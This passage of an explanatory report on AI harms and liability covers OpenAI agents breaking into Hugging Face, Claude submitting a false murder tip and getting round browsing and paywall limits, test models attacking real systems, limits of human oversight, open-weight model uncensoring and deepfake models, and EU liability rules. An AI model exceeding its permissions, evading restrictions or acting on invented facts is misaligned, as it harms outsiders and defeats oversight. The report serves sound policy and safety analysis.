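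These are mainly harms to property and to the confidentiality of other people's data, and they would extend to privacy if the datasets contained personal information. The right to a remedy was also at risk for a few days, because a victim who never learns whose agent did the damage has nobody to sue. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

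California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

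California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts may count violations differently, but the state's demands for changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of related profits probably matter more.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's own account gives this claim some support. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent exchanging messages and others reaching the internet without permission. Axios reports that a security alert led staff to the agents' messages on 27 June, but staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI also had software that reads agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company believes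 the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

No court has ruled on any of this. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after several states had jointly written to the company (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open this month and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

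### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's agents have also affected outsiders. On 9 October, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
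- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on its browsing tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and much less serious than that of earlier incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems.

The best-documented case occurred on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

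Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Listing every action that should be forbidden is as hard as listing every intended use.

If the police had believed the tip, they might have questioned someone who lived nearby about a murder because of an invented memory. That would have affected the person's privacy and, at worst, their liberty. It could also have taken detectives away from real leads, which would have harmed the victim's family. Neither happened, because the website's records marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police.

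Philadelphia police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The delay seems to have been longer, since the dates in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) indicate that police first heard about the tip on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after Claude sent it.

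Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to "persistence", meaning that when a restriction keeps Claude from completing a task, Claude works around it instead of stopping. This explanation fits the cases involving fees and browsing limits, but it fits the murder tip less well because nothing had blocked Claude. That case looks more like a hallucination that Claude acted on before anyone could read it.

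The company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches these actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes software that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

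### The limits of human review

The usual safeguard is to have a person approve an agent's actions. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this tendency in *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Some only had to flag wrong suggestions, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who viewed it favourably. The participants were not supervising agents, but people who do so face the same imbalance in effort. Approving an agent's action takes one click, whereas refusing may mean investigating the problem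 and finishing the task by hand.

Harmful actions are also rare enough to make careful review feel pointless. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who sees 200 a day will come across a harmful one about once a week. Approving everything would take less time and still be right 99.9% of the time.

The agents' speed makes human oversight harder. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events in the July attack, which lasted about two and a half days. Reviewing each event for 30 seconds would take one person about 142 hours, so even two people working day and night could not have kept up. Many of the actions would also have looked harmless in isolation. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days.

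OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At the average rate of those logged events, agents could take about 140 more actions in that time. This is much better than letting a test run for weeks after a warning, but it is too slow to stop a single irreversible act. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

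Paying someone to watch an autonomous system does not ensure that they will step in when needed. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone.

People who use agents regularly seem to stop approving every step. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be supervising sensibly, by watching for trouble instead of routinely approving requests, but the figures do not show whether they interrupted at the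 right moments.

Human review probably works best when it is rare and happens only before actions that are hard to reverse or that affect outsiders. An agent browsing random websites might open thousands of pages but submit very few forms to the police, and a person could easily check those forms. Limiting what an agent can access also helps, because it does not depend on anyone paying attention.

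### How rare unsanctioned actions are

Most agent runs do nothing like this. The published figures differ enormously, however, because companies and testers count different things.

| What the researchers counted | Serious cases | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's widest search | 4 incidents in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Transcripts in that search with signs of internet access | 4 incidents in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
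| Anthropic's first search of cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 3 incidents in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its widest search covered many kinds of tests, training runs and logs, so its result is not a rate for customers' use. The rate of one in 120 million is also too reassuring, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and an agent without it can hardly break into anyone else's systems.

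The last row, from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), overstates the risk in ordinary use. The testers asked the model to carry out an attack in a simulated network, deliberately gave it internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations.

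Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. In the four incidents from its own search, Claude had been falsely told that it was in a simulation without internet access. This does not fully explain what Claude did, because when the researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

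OpenAI's evidence also suggests that finished products behave better than models under test. In the same cybersecurity test, the model's tendency to break into computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is encouraging, but a company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get the same protection.

Newer models show some signs of progress. Anthropic checked recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case in which a model broke out of its test environment to reach outside systems. That result covers only tests run inside the company's own containment tools. The murder tip and similar actions took place on websites the agents were allowed to visit, so better containment would not have prevented them.

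### Driverless cars

Human involvement does not always make a system safer. The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo later reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

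Waymo employs the researchers and chooses where its cars drive, and human crash rates are hard to estimate because people do not report every minor crash. These problems could change the size of Waymo's advantage, but the gap is so large that they are unlikely to explain all of it. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, because at the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over the same distance.

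Many driverless cars can fail at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the street because the traffic lights were out. That month, Waymo also recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after some illegally passed stopped school buses.

Under the formula for added harm, Waymo's cars appear to reduce harm. Researchers can estimate this because driving is one well-defined task, crashes are visible, and governments have counted them for decades. Few comparable records exist for the office work that companies now give to agents. A bank that wants to know whether an agent makes payments more safely than its staff would first have to count how often its staff send money to the wrong account.

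## Copying and adaptation: release that cannot be undone and divided responsibility

When some Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, the company could correct the software in all of them. OpenAI could likewise withdraw the update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. But it cannot correct or withdraw the copies people have downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people download this model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

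### From download to public tool

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot see what they do with it, close their account or install a correction. Filters that check requests and answers are separate programs, so users can leave them out. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is trained into its parameters, but further training can remove it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make this difficult.

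10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) follows what happens to models after someone has deliberately removed their refusals. Different people usually handle each stage:

1. Someone alters a model and publishes the result. The researchers found 3,471 such originals on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026 by at least 1,055 accounts.
2. Others compress the altered models to run on ordinary computers and publish them again. The researchers found 8,164 of these copies, just over half of them from three accounts.
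3. Programmers build the copies into chatbots and other tools. The researchers found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub.

By the third stage, deleting the altered original achieves little, because the copies are on other accounts and other sites.

The researchers classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, since a novelist or a security tester may have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. The totals are approximate because the researchers found the models through keyword searches and used a language model to sort them. The totals also don't measure how many people use the tools or what harm the tools do.

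New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the number of altered models rose sharply, and 10a Labs links it to easier installation. Sites that package and host models can therefore probably slow their spread, even if they cannot reverse it. One of the three accounts behind most of the copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face.

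### Downloadable deepfake models

Image models are just as easy to adapt. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted publicly downloadable variants that people had fine-tuned to depict real individuals. The count covered every model tagged "Celebrity" on the hosting site Civitai, because the study found that models with this tag were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, downloaded 14.9 million times in total since November 2022, or about 430 times each.

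Not all the people depicted were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these were deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. The researchers found no sign that anyone depicted had consented. Many creators said they had needed as few as 20 photographs, fewer than many people have posted online, and a consumer computer was enough.

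These figures count tools, so they don't show how many images were made or how many people were victims. One download could lead to thousands of images or none, and not all of the images would be sexual. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants were also tagged "sexy", but creators had a reason to avoid that tag because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. The figures also leave out variants that people kept to themselves or shared privately, which is more likely to be the case for a model of a classmate.

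In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models that depict real people. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, whose rules already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicts. The ban presumably made the models harder for casual users to find, but it could not delete copies people had already downloaded. The EU's ban on nudification systems likewise cannot delete copies that people already have.

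### The case for openness

Open-weight models are also valuable because their developers cannot control them after release. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, so no update will change how the model behaves. If the hospital keeps good records, a court could rerun a disputed decision years later.

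The UK AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that researchers need access to a model's parameters for some kinds of safety work. The trial of warm and cold chatbots described earlier used an open-weight model, as did the experiments that neutralised internal patterns linked to race and sex.

Open models can also be cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model did not get as far. Low prices help schools and small companies, but this example suggests they also help attackers.

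People can adapt open models to needs that large companies have little commercial reason to meet. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and a model that lets East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for openness and chose examples that favour it, but it also reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined disclosed its training data in the detail that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without that detail, outsiders can test a model for bias but often cannot trace where the bias came from.

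These benefits are easily worth the risk for a model that translates or diagnoses plants. The decision is harder for a model that can break into computer networks, because a developer that misjudges the danger cannot undo the release. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, starting with partial access, so that developers can discover unexpected uses while they can still respond.

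### How far open models trail closed ones

The strongest models are still closed, but models with similar abilities soon become available to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a general index of ability on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

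The gap depends on what is measured. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On AISI's shorter tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. A US government body put the same model about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These comparisons use only released models, and companies may have stronger unreleased ones.

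AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can use the same abilities without a provider's safeguards. A few months may be enough to repair a company's web server, but it is too little time to replace old equipment throughout a hospital and far too little to prepare for a new biological threat.

### Whether filtering training data lasts

Since developers cannot restrict the use of a dangerous ability after releasing a model, some try to prevent the model from learning it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to dangerous biology. The models knew much less about that subject, with no measured loss elsewhere. They also resisted further training on up to about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of the kind of material removed, more than ten times as much as earlier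 safeguards had withstood. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

Ten times as much is still inexpensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filtering in the earlier study would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. In their own experiments on models that learn from protein sequences, leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them, but further training restored the lost performance for about $80 even in the largest model.

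Getting the data may be the harder part. The fairly harmless biology material that O'Brien and colleagues used, together with related tests, cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble. That difficulty would stop many beginners, but probably not a government. It would also no longer protect anyone once one capable group had restored a model's knowledge and published the result.

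The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or the models found it through a search tool. Filtering also seems to work better for specialised knowledge than for general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

Researchers disagree about whether filtering makes models more resistant to tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the apparent effect in the biology study depends on how a model's parameters are arranged. It reports reproducing the effect in an unfiltered model using little compute, and concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance.

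*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tests a newer method that goes further than filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge during training. The model then needed more than 20 times as much data to learn that knowledge as a model trained with filtering alone, but the test used a model with just one billion parameters. Filtering takes few enough resources to be worth doing, but nobody has yet shown that any safeguard will stop a determined person who has the right data.

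### What each company knows and can change

Providers of hosted models can correct or withdraw them, but they share control with other companies. For example, a software company might build a tool on a hosted model to rank tenants' repair requests by urgency, and a housing association might use it.

| Who | What they know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The training data and the results of general tests, but little about housing repairs | The model, its safeguards and who may use it |
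| Application builder | Its own instructions and tests, but not the training data | The instructions, extra checks and the choice of model |
| Housing association (the deployer) | Its buildings, its tenants and how its staff use the ranking | Whether to use the tool, and whether staff also read the requests |
| Tenant (the affected person) | That nobody has come | Almost nothing, apart from complaining |

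Suppose a tenant reports "a smell of rotten eggs near the boiler", which can mean a gas leak. The tool ranks the request as low priority, and an explosion injures the tenant. The model's developer may have released an update that made the model misinterpret the phrase, the tool's builder may never have tested the phrase, and the housing association may have stopped reading the requests. Any of the three could have prevented the accident, and each can plausibly blame the other two.

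The original provider of an open-weight model may not know that a tool built on it exists, and strangers may have altered the model before the tool was built. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face are of models that people have adapted at least twice. Casper and colleagues warn that a single participant in a long chain of adaptations can introduce harmful behaviour, and that such chains make it harder to work out who is accountable.

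### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Responsibility is clearer when one company controls everything the customer sees. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flying to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page on the website correctly said that Air Canada did not give this discount after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

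Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this argument. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

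The false statement was in writing, the loss was easy to calculate, and Air Canada had chosen to offer customers the chatbot, so the tribunal did not need to know how it worked or who had built it. If a supplier was at fault, Air Canada could try to recover the money from that supplier without involving Moffatt.

The injured tenant's case is harder because the cause is disputed and several companies contributed. Contracts can also shift the cost. Suppose the damage is €400,000, and the provider's contract limits what it owes the builder to the €5,000 in fees the builder paid over the past year. If the tenant sues only the builder and wins, the builder has to pay the other €395,000 itself. If the builder goes bankrupt, the tenant may receive very little.

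The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. It wants those best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it. This is a good principle, but the responsible organisation will differ from fault to fault. Only the provider can retrain the model, but it can't make sure that the housing association's staff read the requests. The association can, and it would have less reason to if a rule always blamed the provider.

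### The new EU rules on product liability

From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive will make some of these claims easier. Under product liability, a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. The directive makes clear that software, including AI systems that people use online, is a product. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that their own updates cause.

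The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim. The tenant could therefore claim from the application builder and, if the model itself was defective, probably from the model's provider too.

The directive also addresses victims' difficulty in obtaining evidence. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that a product is defective if:

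- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If a case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can still try to disprove any of these presumptions.

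The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal files. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses on their own, so it would not have helped Moffatt. It also does not treat information as a product, so courts will have to decide whether dangerous advice from a chatbot is a defect in the software or merely bad information. Products on the market before the new rules apply remain under the old ones, from 1985.

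Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, even if the company knows little about how it was made.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims over some of the harms that the product rules leave out. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 for claims based on a company's fault, which can include discrimination claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. People whose rights an AI system has violated can still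 bring claims under data protection, equality and national liability law, but without the proposed presumption.

### Which AI Act duties apply now

The AI Act mostly sets duties for companies to meet before harm occurs, and these duties apply in stages. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as seriously harmful manipulation |
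| 2 August 2025 | Documentation and copyright duties for providers of general-purpose models, and safety duties for models with systemic risk. Models released earlier have until August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | A duty to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The Commission can also now enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 (postponed from August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing |
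| 2 August 2028 (postponed from August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts |

The delay also affects compensation. Until the high-risk duties take effect, victims cannot use a company's failure to meet them to establish a presumption that its product is defective.

Providers of general-purpose models have to tell application builders what their models can and cannot do. Most open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so a builder who uses one may have to test it to learn its capabilities and limits.

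People who alter a model often have no duties as its provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A modification that large would cost millions of euros for a leading model, but removing a model's safeguards can cost less than a hundred euros.
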